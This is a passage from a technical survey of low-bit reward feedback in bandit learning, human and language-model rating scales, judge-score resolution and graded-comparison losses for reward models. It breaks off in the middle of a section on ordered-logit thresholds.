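The guarantee on regret gets worse when rewards lie in a wide range, between −λ and λ, but have a standard deviation σ much smaller than λ. The bound then grows in proportion to λ/σ, because the rounded rewards can have a standard deviation as large as λ and the worst-case regret scales with it. In simulations with 100 arms, a λ of 100 and a reward variance of 0.1, one-bit rounding usually led to far more regret than exact rewards did. Using three or five bits on an evenly spaced scale reduced the regret, but it was still higher than with exact rewards, especially when the arms had similar means.

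Hanna and colleagues' solution, QuBan, works even when rewards are unbounded. It places levels σ apart along the whole number line and stochastically rounds each reward to one of the two levels on either side of it, so the error never exceeds σ. Because most rewards fall near the arm's mean, the learner broadcasts its current estimate of the mean, and the device that observes the reward uses short codes for levels near the estimate and longer ones for distant levels. Code length grows only with the logarithm of a level's distance from the estimate. Suppose σ is 0.1, the estimate is 0.52 and the reward is 0.57. The device sends 0.6 with probability 0.7 and 0.5 with probability 0.3, and three bits are enough for either.

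The estimate changes the code lengths but not the levels. If the levels moved with the estimate, the rounding error would depend on earlier rewards, which would violate the assumption in standard bandit proofs that each reward depends only on the arm pulled.

QuBan multiplies the underlying algorithm's regret bound by at most 1.5 and, in the long run, uses at most 3.4 bits per reward on average. The theorem assumes that the noise is subgaussian (its tails are no heavier than a bell curve's) and that the designer knows σ. Overestimating σ raises the regret bound proportionally, while underestimating it only makes the messages longer. In the simulations, QuBan used about 3 bits per reward and had little or no more regret than a learner with 32-bit rewards.

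Hanna and colleagues also prove that, for some Gaussian rewards, any scheme that meets four fairly strict conditions must average at least 2.2 bits per reward. The device must have no memory, the learner must be able to decode each message without separators, regret must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, and the rounding error must be subgaussian with a scale of at most σ/2. They include the condition on the rounding error because it makes the usual proofs work, so the theorem doesn't rule out low regret with fewer bits.

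### Thresholds that follow the answers

One bit per reward can be enough, even when rewards span a wide range, if the learner chooses what the bit means. *Sequential 1-bit Mean Estimation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Lau and Scarlett, 2025) studies a learner that estimates the mean of a distribution by asking whether each new sample lies in a chosen interval. The learner starts with a binary search for the median, which is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. It then divides the range around the median into regions that get wider with distance and applies a form of stochastic rounding within each one. Rounding over the whole range at once would be less efficient.

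Lau and Scarlett (2026), in *Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes*, simplify the questions to whether a sample exceeds a threshold, and remove the remaining inefficiencies. Suppose the learner wants to estimate a mean between −λ and λ to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ. The number of samples n that their method needs then satisfies

$$n \le C\,\bigl[(\sigma/\epsilon)^2 \log(1/\delta) + \log(\lambda/\sigma)\bigr]$$

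where C is a constant. The first term is what a learner with exact samples would need, and the second is the cost of the search. This result requires independent samples, known bounds λ and σ, and tails somewhat lighter than a finite variance alone guarantees. If the variance is the only thing known to be finite, one-bit answers cost an extra factor of log(σ/ε), and no method can avoid it. Rare large values could then lie at many different distances from the centre, and no single one-bit question is informative about all of them.

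The learner must be able to adjust its thresholds as the answers arrive. If it fixes them all in advance, it must ask enough questions about every value the mean might take. The following table compares the options when λ is 100 times σ. It ignores constant and logarithmic factors and assumes that the learner wants an estimate precise enough that the initial search takes only a small share of the questions.

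| What the learner receives | Samples needed | Relative to exact rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rewards | σ²/ε² | 1 |
| One bit, thresholds adjusted to earlier answers | σ²/ε² | 1 |
| One bit, thresholds fixed in advance | at least λσ/ε² | at least 100 |
| One bit, stochastic rounding over [−λ, λ] | λ²/ε² | 10,000 |

Most of the range penalty therefore comes from placing thresholds where no rewards fall. Robson reached a similar conclusion with a model of utility in which thresholds move towards the outcomes a person encounters.

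Threshold questions suit quantiles even better than means. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (Lau and Scarlett, 2025) studies a learner that looks for the arm with the highest value of a chosen quantile, such as the median. The share of rewards below a threshold directly shows whether the threshold is above or below the median, regardless of the size of any outliers. Locating a median on [0, 10] to within 0.01 means choosing among about 1,000 positions, which takes about ten halvings of the range. On [0, 1] it takes about seven. Each halving requires repeated questions because the answers are noisy.

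The number of pulls grows only with the logarithm of λ/ε, where ε is now the shortfall from the best arm that the learner will accept. This is close to a lower bound that holds even for learners that see exact rewards, so the one-bit limit adds few pulls. However, the learner only has to name a good arm at the end, so regret along the way doesn't count. The median can also favour a different arm from the mean. An arm that gives a reward of 1 in 45% of pulls and 0 otherwise has a higher mean than an arm that always gives 0.4, but its median is 0.

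### Averaging before rounding

The range matters less if the device can store past rewards, because it can average out the noise before it rounds. In *One-bit feedback is sufficient for upper confidence bound policies*, Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020) place an observer at each arm that stores all the rewards from that arm. The observer rounds the running average and sends it to the learner one bit per pull. The first message is one bit long, the next two are two bits long, the next four are three bits long, and so on.

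Longer messages are more precise but take more pulls to arrive, and some of those pulls go to poor arms. The lengths can grow slowly because the average is uncertain too. After 10,000 pulls of an arm whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average has a standard error of 0.001. By then, the messages are 11 bits long and the rounding error is less than 0.0005, so better resolution would hardly help.

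Vial and colleagues prove that, as the number of rounds grows, the ratio of regret with one-bit feedback to regret with full rewards has a limit of at most 1. They assume independent rewards between 0 and 1, a single best arm, and conditions on the algorithm that both UCB1 and the more refined KL-UCB satisfy. This does not contradict the 2.2-bit bound, which covers only devices without memory. In experiments with five arms and 10,000 rounds, one-bit feedback produced nearly the same regret as full rewards throughout. KL-UCB with one-bit feedback had much lower regret than UCB1 with full rewards, so the choice of algorithm mattered more than the number of bits.

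Even one bit per pull can be more than the learner needs. *Batched Stochastic Linear Bandits with 1-Bit Communication Constraints* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) considers a device that observes a batch of B rewards, sends one bit about the batch and then discards it. The expected reward is a linear function of d features of the chosen action. The paper's method achieves a regret of order dB + d√T over T pulls, apart from logarithmic factors. With large sets of actions, the best possible guarantee with unlimited communication is of order d√T, so one bit per batch achieves nearly the same order of regret for batches of up to about √T pulls. For a million pulls, batches of 1,000 would require only 1,000 bits in total.

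With larger batches, the one-bit limit becomes a constraint even when the rewards have no noise. The learner needs 10 bits, and therefore ten batches, to identify the best of 1,024 well-separated actions. Until then, it may lose a constant amount on every pull.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

These theorems assume independent noise and repeated draws from the same distribution, so errors cancel as the learner collects more rewards. An adversary who alters the rewards would violate these assumptions. A reward model also violates them because its errors are systematic. It normally gives the same response the same score every time, and it may make the same mistake on many similar responses.

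Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the score of every long answer. A long answer worth 0.5 then gets 0.7, and a short answer worth 0.6 gets 0.6. A learner with exact scores will settle on the long answer, and so will a learner with stochastically rounded scores, but more slowly. More bits would help a learner find the highest-scoring answer sooner, but they wouldn't correct the score. Both learners would have low regret as these theorems define it, because they compare the learner's reward with the highest available reward, not with the quality that the reward stands for.

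A language model in training also rarely writes the same long response twice, whereas a bandit algorithm may pull the same arm thousands of times. If stochastic rounding turns two responses' scores of 0.6 and 0.4 into one bit each, the better response gets the higher reward 36% of the time, the worse one does 16% of the time, and they tie 48% of the time. The policy can still improve over many such comparisons, because what it learns from one response carries over to similar ones, but each update is noisier.

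Developers don't need to accept this noise, since a reward model's score can reach the training code at full precision. The bandit results are more relevant to the human feedback that trains the reward model, because a user who presses a thumbs-up button sends only one bit, and different users' errors are at least partly independent.

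## How finely people and language models can rate

A form with more than two options can collect more than one bit per rating, but people may not judge finely enough to use all the options. Psychologists have measured how finely people judge by treating a person as a communication channel and calculating how much the person's answers narrow down what they saw or heard.

### How many levels a person can use

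Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, brought together the early experiments. In one of them, listeners heard single tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second and answered each with a number. They never confused two or three different tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. The information an answer transmits is

$$I = H(\text{tone}) - H(\text{tone} \mid \text{answer})$$

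where $H$ is uncertainty in bits, which is $\log_2 N$ for $N$ equally likely tones. With 14 tones, the uncertainty starts at 3.8 bits. However many tones there were, the answers never removed much more than 2.5 bits, which is enough to pick one of about six alternatives. The remaining 1.3 bits are like a choice between two or three tones.

The ceiling was 2.3 bits for loudness (about five levels), 1.9 bits for saltiness (about four) and 3.25 bits for the position of a pointer on a line (nine or ten). Across all the qualities Miller lists, it averaged 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels. More response options didn't raise the ceiling. In the pointer experiment, people conveyed the same amount of information whether they could answer with any number from 0 to 100 or only with the positions in use.

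Changing the range of pitches by a factor of about 20 also had little effect on the information transmitted. Listeners who could tell five high tones apart in one session and five low tones apart in another could not tell all ten apart in a combined set. The limit therefore seems to be on the number of levels a rater can tell apart, which spread out to cover whatever range the rater expects, much as the thresholds do in Robson's model of utility. If the same holds for written answers, adding some terrible answers to a batch of good ones will make it harder for raters to tell the good ones apart.

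Tones are much simpler than written answers, which differ in many respects at once. When tones varied in both pitch and loudness, listeners' judgments conveyed 3.1 bits, more than for either quality alone but less than the 4.8 bits for the two added together. Separate ratings for accuracy and clarity may similarly convey more than one overall rating, though probably less than twice as much. Miller's figures are for items judged one at a time, but people can hear much smaller differences between two tones played in succession, which is an argument for asking raters to compare answers.

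### Reliability, information and preference

Miller noted that psychologists had long used seven-point scales because finer ones didn't seem to add much. Preston and Colman tested this in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000). They asked 149 people, mostly undergraduates, to rate five aspects of the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated every aspect on 11 scales, ten with 2 to 11 options and one running from 0 to 100. After one to three weeks, 129 filled in the questionnaire again. The table shows some of the results. Reliability is the correlation between the ratings from the two sittings, validity is the correlation with an overall rating of the shop or restaurant, and the last two columns are the respondents' marks out of 100 for the scales.

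| Options | Reliability | Validity | Quick to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 84 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 82 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 78 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 71 | 79 |

Reliability peaked at eight or nine options and was significantly lower with 101. Validity did not fall with 101 options, but none of the differences in validity were statistically significant. The overall rating also ran from 0 to 100, which may have favoured the 101-option scale.

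The validity figures make the shortest scales look better than they are, because they use each person's total over five questions, and five two-point answers can add up to six different totals. Preston and Colman also correlated each person's single answer about an aspect with that person's combined score for the same aspect across all the scales. This correlation was 0.87 for the two-point scale and 0.96 or 0.97 for scales with six or more options.

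A more reliable rating scale can convey less information. If people always repeated their answers on a two-point scale, it would be perfectly reliable, but each answer would convey at most one bit. Ratings from 0 to 100 that vary between sittings with a standard deviation of 5 points are less reliable, yet each conveys more than two bits if the true values are spread evenly over the scale. Information matters more when a designer can average many ratings, because averaging reduces the random variation that makes single ratings unreliable.

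Earlier studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. According to Preston and Colman's review, Garner's 1960 study found that people conveyed the most information with more than 20 options. A 1985 simulation by Cicchetti and colleagues found that agreement between raters improved up to seven options but barely improved from seven to 100.

Respondents found short scales quick to use, but gave the two-point scale only 18 out of 100 for letting them express their feelings. Considering speed, expressiveness and ease of use together, they liked the ten-point scale best. Preston and Colman generally recommend seven, nine or ten options, but suggest five or even three for people in a hurry, who might otherwise get frustrated.

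More recent advice is similar. University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019) reports on a study by Simms, who considers six options enough and doubts that more would help much. He also favours an even number, because a middle option lets people avoid taking a side. Five points may be slightly too few, because people in the usability tests in *Response Interpolation and Scale Sensitivity* tried to answer between two points more often on five-point scales than on seven-point ones.

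### The same judgment at different points

Shifting the numbers printed on a rating scale can change people's answers, whereas adding a constant to all Bradley-Terry scores doesn't change the preferences they predict. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey that asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone saw a ladder with 11 steps, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Of the people whose steps were numbered from 0 to 10, 34% chose one of the lowest six, compared with 13% of those whose steps were numbered from −5 to 5. With the second group's answers converted to the 0 to 10 scale, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3, respectively.

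Schwarz and colleagues think people read 0 as an absence of success and −5 as outright failure. The effect was just as strong when students rated their parents, which suggests that it doesn't depend on reluctance to give oneself a negative score. The numbers on a scale also affect how people interpret someone else's rating. In another experiment, students saw how satisfied a person was with their own health and guessed how often that person had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 2.2 visits on average if the rating was −4 on the scale from −5 to 5, but 1.0 if it was the equivalent 1 on the scale from 0 to 10.

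The number of points on a rating scale can also shift the average rating. *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?* (Dawes, 2008) describes a telephone survey that asked groups of 300, 250 and 185 people the same eight questions. Each group used a different scale, with five, seven or ten points. When the answers were rescaled to scores out of ten, the five- and seven-point scales gave the same average, while the ten-point scale's average was 0.3 points lower (p = 0.04). The spread and shape of the answers hardly differed. Dawes concludes that researchers can convert old results to a new scale with a simple adjustment. A developer who keeps only the responses rated above a fixed cut-off would need to make the same adjustment, or changing the scale would change how many responses pass.

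Honest raters differ in a similar way. Suppose a lenient rater would score two answers 8 and 6, and a strict rater would score them 6 and 4. If the strict rater scores only the better answer and the lenient rater only the worse one, both answers get a 6. Either rater would have ranked the two answers correctly if asked to compare them.

### Items with more than one right rating

Sometimes an item has no single right rating, however careful the rater is. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two causes. An instruction can be ambiguous because there is too little context to show what the speaker meant, or vague because it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

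*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to collect ratings in such cases. A forced-choice form requires the rater to pick one option, while a response-set form asks for every option that seems reasonable. Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Thirty find only "yes" reasonable, 30 find only "no" reasonable, and 40 find both reasonable. On a response-set form, 70 people select "yes". On a forced-choice form, only 30 people select "yes" if the 40 who find both reasonable all pick "no". The forced-choice result would be the same if 30 people were sure of "yes" and 70 were sure of "no".

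Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices reveal their response sets only when the form has an option for each possible set. In the example, adding "maybe" for people who would accept either answer is enough. In their simulations, one rating per item on such a form was as useful for choosing an automatic rater as three ratings per item on a form without the extra option. A finer scale wouldn't solve the problem, because 5 out of 10 could mean that a comment is mildly toxic or that it has two readings.

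The form matters when developers test a language-model judge, a language model prompted to rate outputs in place of people. If a judge holds the same views as the 100 people but chooses "yes" whenever both answers are reasonable, it will seem to disagree with them.

Guerdan and colleagues found a real case in a dataset of online comments that recorded "not toxic" and "hard to say" as one answer. If none of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human decision to allow or suppress a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small 6% of the time. If 40% of them would have accepted "toxic", Claude matched the decision 42% of the time and Mistral Small 100%. The dataset doesn't contain enough information to determine which model is the better judge. The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*,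 covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by validating against forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

### People and models on three scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the rating scale affects how well language-model judges agree with people. Six language models rated 5,497 items from six benchmarks (standard test sets) on each of three scales, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students rated a sample of 150 items, 25 from each benchmark, on the same scales.

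The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and an error. For a single rater,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance from that source. If one rater gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, but the ICC is only 0.33 because the second rater is always two points higher. To compare people with models, Li and colleagues treated the average of the 12 people as one rater and the average of the six models as the other.

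| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

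Agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, both overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The 0 to 100 scale did best on sentence similarity, and the 0 to 10 scale did best on open-ended answers. These two exceptions may be due to chance, since each benchmark had 25 items and an ordinary correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.15 with that many items. For a correlation of 0.85 on 150 items, the standard error is about 0.02, so even the overall lead of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is small relative to the error, although using the same items on every scale makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The lower agreement on 0 to 10 is clearer but harder to explain, since a simple effect of range would put agreement on that scale between agreement on the other two.

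The type of task affected reliability much more than the scale did. On the scale from 0 to 5, the panel of models had a reliability of 0.969 for sentence similarity but only 0.573 for summaries, compared with the human panel's 0.930 for summaries. Some models also gave inconsistent ratings when the scale changed. After Li and colleagues rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1, the ICC between the small model Mistral 7B's ratings on the three scales was 0.972 for toxicity but only 0.479 for open-ended answers.

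Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study varied the range but not the number of available levels. A rater could express the same judgment as 3.7 out of 5, 7.4 out of 10 or 74 out of 100. The results can't show whether six levels work better than 11 or 101, or what would happen if raters had to use whole numbers. If raters mostly chose whole numbers, the scales also differed in resolution, and the design can't separate that effect from the effect of range. Averaging also hides some of the coarseness, because the mean of 12 whole-number ratings can fall between whole numbers.

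### Scores that bunch together

Language-model judges often leave much of a scale unused. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) examines judges that rate solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models used a broad part of the scale, but two Qwen3 models gave most solutions scores close to 10, and this tendency was stronger in the larger one. If a judge gives 90% of solutions a 10 and the rest a 9, each score conveys at most 0.47 bits, less than half of the 1 bit that a thumbs-up button can convey.

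One remedy is to average repeated scores from the same judge. If a judge scores every solution 9 or 10, and gives solution A a 10 with probability 0.9 and solution B a 10 with probability 0.7, a single pair of scores ties 66% of the time. With 64 calls per solution, the averages will be close to 9.9 and 9.7, and the gap of 0.2 is about three times its standard error. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* uses 64 calls per solution to test whether prompt wording affects the GPT-OSS judges. Different prompts shifted the scores, but the resulting rankings had correlations above 0.9.

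It is often cheaper to read the judge's probabilities directly. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Weighting each score $s$ by its probability $p(s)$ gives the expected score

$$\bar{s} = \sum_s s \, p(s)$$

This gives 9.9 for solution A and 9.7 for solution B, with one call each and no sampling noise. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that different assessments can have the same most likely score but different expected scores. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". It describes the sampled verdict as a one-bit degradation of this number, with many ties. For example, if the probability of "yes" is 0.95 for one answer and 0.55 for another, "yes" is the more likely verdict for both.

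*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) represents a true score of 3.7 as a probability of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. Sampling one score from that distribution is stochastic rounding to a whole number, while the expected score is exactly 3.7.

Several studies have found the extra resolution useful. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the mean of the judge's distribution did better than the most likely score. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which used language models to score companies' climate disclosures, found that weighting by probability separated companies on an "A List" from the rest better overall. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat single decoded scores. However, the best score range varied with the judge and the dataset,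 which is a reason not to treat 0 to 5 as a general rule for language models.

The expected score still discards information. A judge that is certain of 4 and a judge split evenly between 3 and 5 both have an expected score of 4, although the second may be rating an answer that can be read in two ways. JudgeMoE therefore combines the full distributions of several judges before computing a final score.

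*Auditing the Judge* notes that one commercial interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, which could hide part of the score distribution on a scale from 0 to 100. If a judge writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning may nearly determine the score, so the token probabilities for the score can understate the judge's uncertainty. Sampling several complete judgments captures more of this uncertainty but takes more compute. Neither method corrects a judge's systematic errors, so developers still have to check the scores against human ratings or answers of known quality.

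## Learning a reward model from graded comparisons

A plain comparison records which answer the annotator preferred but not by how much, so Bradley-Terry training has to estimate the gap from disagreements over many similar pairs. Grades such as "significantly better" or "slightly better" provide some of that information directly with each comparison.

The datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 contain graded comparisons, labelled from −3 for "significantly worse" to 3 for "significantly better", with 0 for answers of about equal quality. The labels are ordered, but the distances between them are not specified, so developers must decide how much more a strong preference should count than a weak one.

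### Adjusting the Bradley-Terry loss

The early methods kept the usual loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score, and added a number for the strength of the preference. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists margins and soft labels as the ways to do this. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, add a third and give typical settings for each:

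1. For Llama 2, Meta's developers subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap, so the loss became $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$. They tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better".
2. The developers of HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by a weight $w$ of 3, 2 or 1, which gives $-w\log\sigma(\Delta)$.
3. Apple's developers used soft labels, which treat the strength of a preference as a probability $p$. The loss is $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, with values of $p$ such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

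The three losses can affect the same pair very differently. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores apart when the gap between them is already 2. A negative number means the loss pulls the scores together. The ordinary loss would push them apart with a strength of 0.12 whatever the label.

| Label | Margin | Weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
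| Better | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| Slightly better | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| Negligibly better | 0.12 | no setting | −0.23 |

With a margin or a weight, the gradient always acts to widen the reward gap, though it shrinks as the gap grows, so neither method gives a pair a finite target. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times. Soft labels set a finite target, the gap where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. This target is 2.94 for "significantly better", 1.73 for "better", 1.10 for "slightly better" and 0.62 for "negligibly better".

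Afsharrad and colleagues object that these methods have no underlying model of how people choose a label, so developers have to set the numbers by hand. HelpSteer2's developers used weights of 3, 2 and 1, while *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses 10, 3 and 1 for one of its baselines. The labels themselves don't show whether a strong preference should count three or ten times as much as a weak one.

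### Labels that are right on average

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu and colleagues define each soft label as a number $Z$ between 0 and 1 that estimates the share of the population that would prefer the first answer. When the options are "worse", "same" and "better", the labels are 0, 0.5 and 1. The loss is the soft-label loss above, with $Z$ in place of $p$.

Liu and colleagues assume only that the labels are right on average. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, the labels that annotators give to this pair must average 0.8. For a binary form, this follows from choosing annotators at random, since each has an 80% chance of preferring the first answer. For a finer form, it is a further assumption about how people use the options. They call this assumption the "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The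 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight, although individual guesses were often far off.

Because the loss is linear in $Z$, its average depends on the labels only through their average. With unlimited data, two-level and five-level labels would therefore give the same reward model if both are right on average. Finer labels help when data are limited because they are less noisy.

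Suppose the true preference is 0.8 and annotators use only the two levels on either side of it. Their labels must average 0.8, which determines how often they use each level.

| Available labels | Labels given | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 (20%), 1 (80%) | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 (40%), 1 (60%) | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 (80%), 1 (20%) | 0.01 |

If the true preference is $t$ and the neighbouring levels are $a$ and $b$, the variance is $(t-a)(b-t)$. This is also the variance of stochastic rounding, with annotators doing the rounding. A developer would need 16 two-level labels, six three-level labels or one five-level label to estimate the preference for this pair equally well. Finer scales reduce the number of labels needed by less when people nearly all agree on a pair. At a true preference of 0.99, even two-level labels have a variance of only 0.01.

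Liu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit chance patterns. Give each of the $n$ training pairs a random sign $\varepsilon_i$, either 1 or −1, and multiply the pair's loss by it. Then find the reward model $h$, among all those the network could represent, for which the sum is largest:

$$\text{Rad} = \frac{1}{n}\,E\left[\sup_{h}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i\,\ell(Z_i, h_i)\right]$$

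Here $\ell(Z_i, h_i)$ is the loss of model $h$ on pair $i$, and the expectation is over the signs and the training data. The signs carry no information, so a large value means that some model in the class can match almost any random pattern. A standard result then limits how far a model's performance on new pairs can fall short of its performance in training. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

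$$\text{expected loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2\,\text{Rad} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The theorem covers cases where the coarse label equals the fine label plus noise that averages zero for each value of the fine label. In these cases, complexity is never higher with fine labels than with coarse ones. This is because, for any fixed set of signs, the largest sum is a convex function of the labels, and adding zero-mean noise to the input of a convex function can't lower the function's average value.

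Any label that is right on average has this relation to a binary label, because flipping a coin that lands on 1 with probability $Z$ turns the label $Z$ into a binary one. Such labels therefore always do at least as well as binary ones on this measure, but more levels aren't always better. If people are evenly split, annotators with the options 0, 0.5 and 1 can all choose 0.5, so the variance is zero. With the options 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, they have to divide between the middle two, and the variance is 0.028. The theorem also compares only upper limits on error, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a developer would gain.

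### An experiment with simulated labels

To measure the gain, Liu and colleagues used a reward model of 27 billion parameters to score both answers in each of about 77,000 comparisons from a public dataset. They treated the preference probabilities from these scores as the truth and drew two-level, three-level and five-level labels from them, with the five levels at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They trained two small reward models, based on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, five times on each kind of label. The table shows how often the models scored the better answer higher on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a standard test of chat, safety and reasoning.

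| Training labels | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On the held-out pairs, the differences are about the same size as the variation between training runs. On RewardBench, going from two levels to three adds about 3.5 percentage points for both models, while going from three to five adds 0.8 points for Llama and practically nothing for Gemma. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting annotators mark a tie.

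The size of the gain also depends on the loss. Liu and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between two scores once the gap reaches a set size. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 75.8% with two levels to 76.6% with five, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

The large model's original scores implied near-certain preferences for most pairs. Liu and colleagues divided the score differences by 6.7 so that typical preferences were between 0.6 and 0.7, which they considered more realistic because two datasets with graded ratings contained many weak preferences. This scaling favours fine labels, because when the true preference is 0.65, a two-level label is wrong 35% of the time, while the sampling procedure makes a three-level label either correct or a tie.

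Liu and colleagues generated the labels from the true probabilities, so the labels were guaranteed to be right on average. The experiment shows how much finer labels help when this assumption holds, but it can't show whether human annotators' labels meet it.

### Ties as training data

Developers often discard ties because the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss cannot represent them. With the soft-label loss, a tie is a label of 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. Liu and colleagues tested the effect using training sets of 32,768 pairs with different shares of ties.

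| Share of ties | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

A model trained only on ties can minimise its loss by giving every answer the same score, so it learns nothing useful. When ties made up a smaller share of the training data, accuracy on held-out pairs rose by up to 1.2 points for Llama and 1.7 for Gemma. The results on RewardBench are less clear, because Llama did best with 75% ties and Gemma with 25%, and most of the differences are within about two standard deviations.

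Ties had a much larger effect on the size of the score gaps. When the share of ties rose from zero to 25%, the loss against the reference preferences, which penalises overconfidence, fell from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma and from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama. The sampling procedure probably explains this. If the true preference is 0.8, a three-level label is 0.5 in 40% of cases and 1 in the rest. Without the ties, only the 1s are left, so the labels average 1 instead of 0.8 and training keeps widening the gap. Discarding ties therefore breaks the assumption that labels are right on average. The Llama 3 developers discarded weak preferences, which could inflate score gaps in the same way.

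In real annotation, dropping ties would also shrink the dataset. Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs constant, so their comparison doesn't measure the effect of losing that data.

Another way to use ties is to give them their own probability. The Rao-Kupper model of 1967 adds a parameter λ, which is at least 1, and sets

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \lambda e^{r_B}}$$

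The probability that B beats A has the same form, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If two answers have equal scores and λ is 2, each outcome has a probability of one third. If λ is 1, ties have zero probability and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Liu and colleagues consider the tie model needlessly complicated for reward modelling because policy training uses only the scores, λ is one more setting to tune, and a five-level version would need several such settings. The last two objections are much weaker if the model can learn these settings from the data.

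### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues do this with an ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ordered categories. It assumes that an annotator perceives the score difference Δ plus some random noise, and that thresholds divide the line of possible differences into one interval per label. The annotator gives the label of the interval in which the perceived difference falls. If a label's interval runs from $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ to $\zeta_{\text{high}}$, its probability is

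$$P(\text{label}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - \Delta)$$

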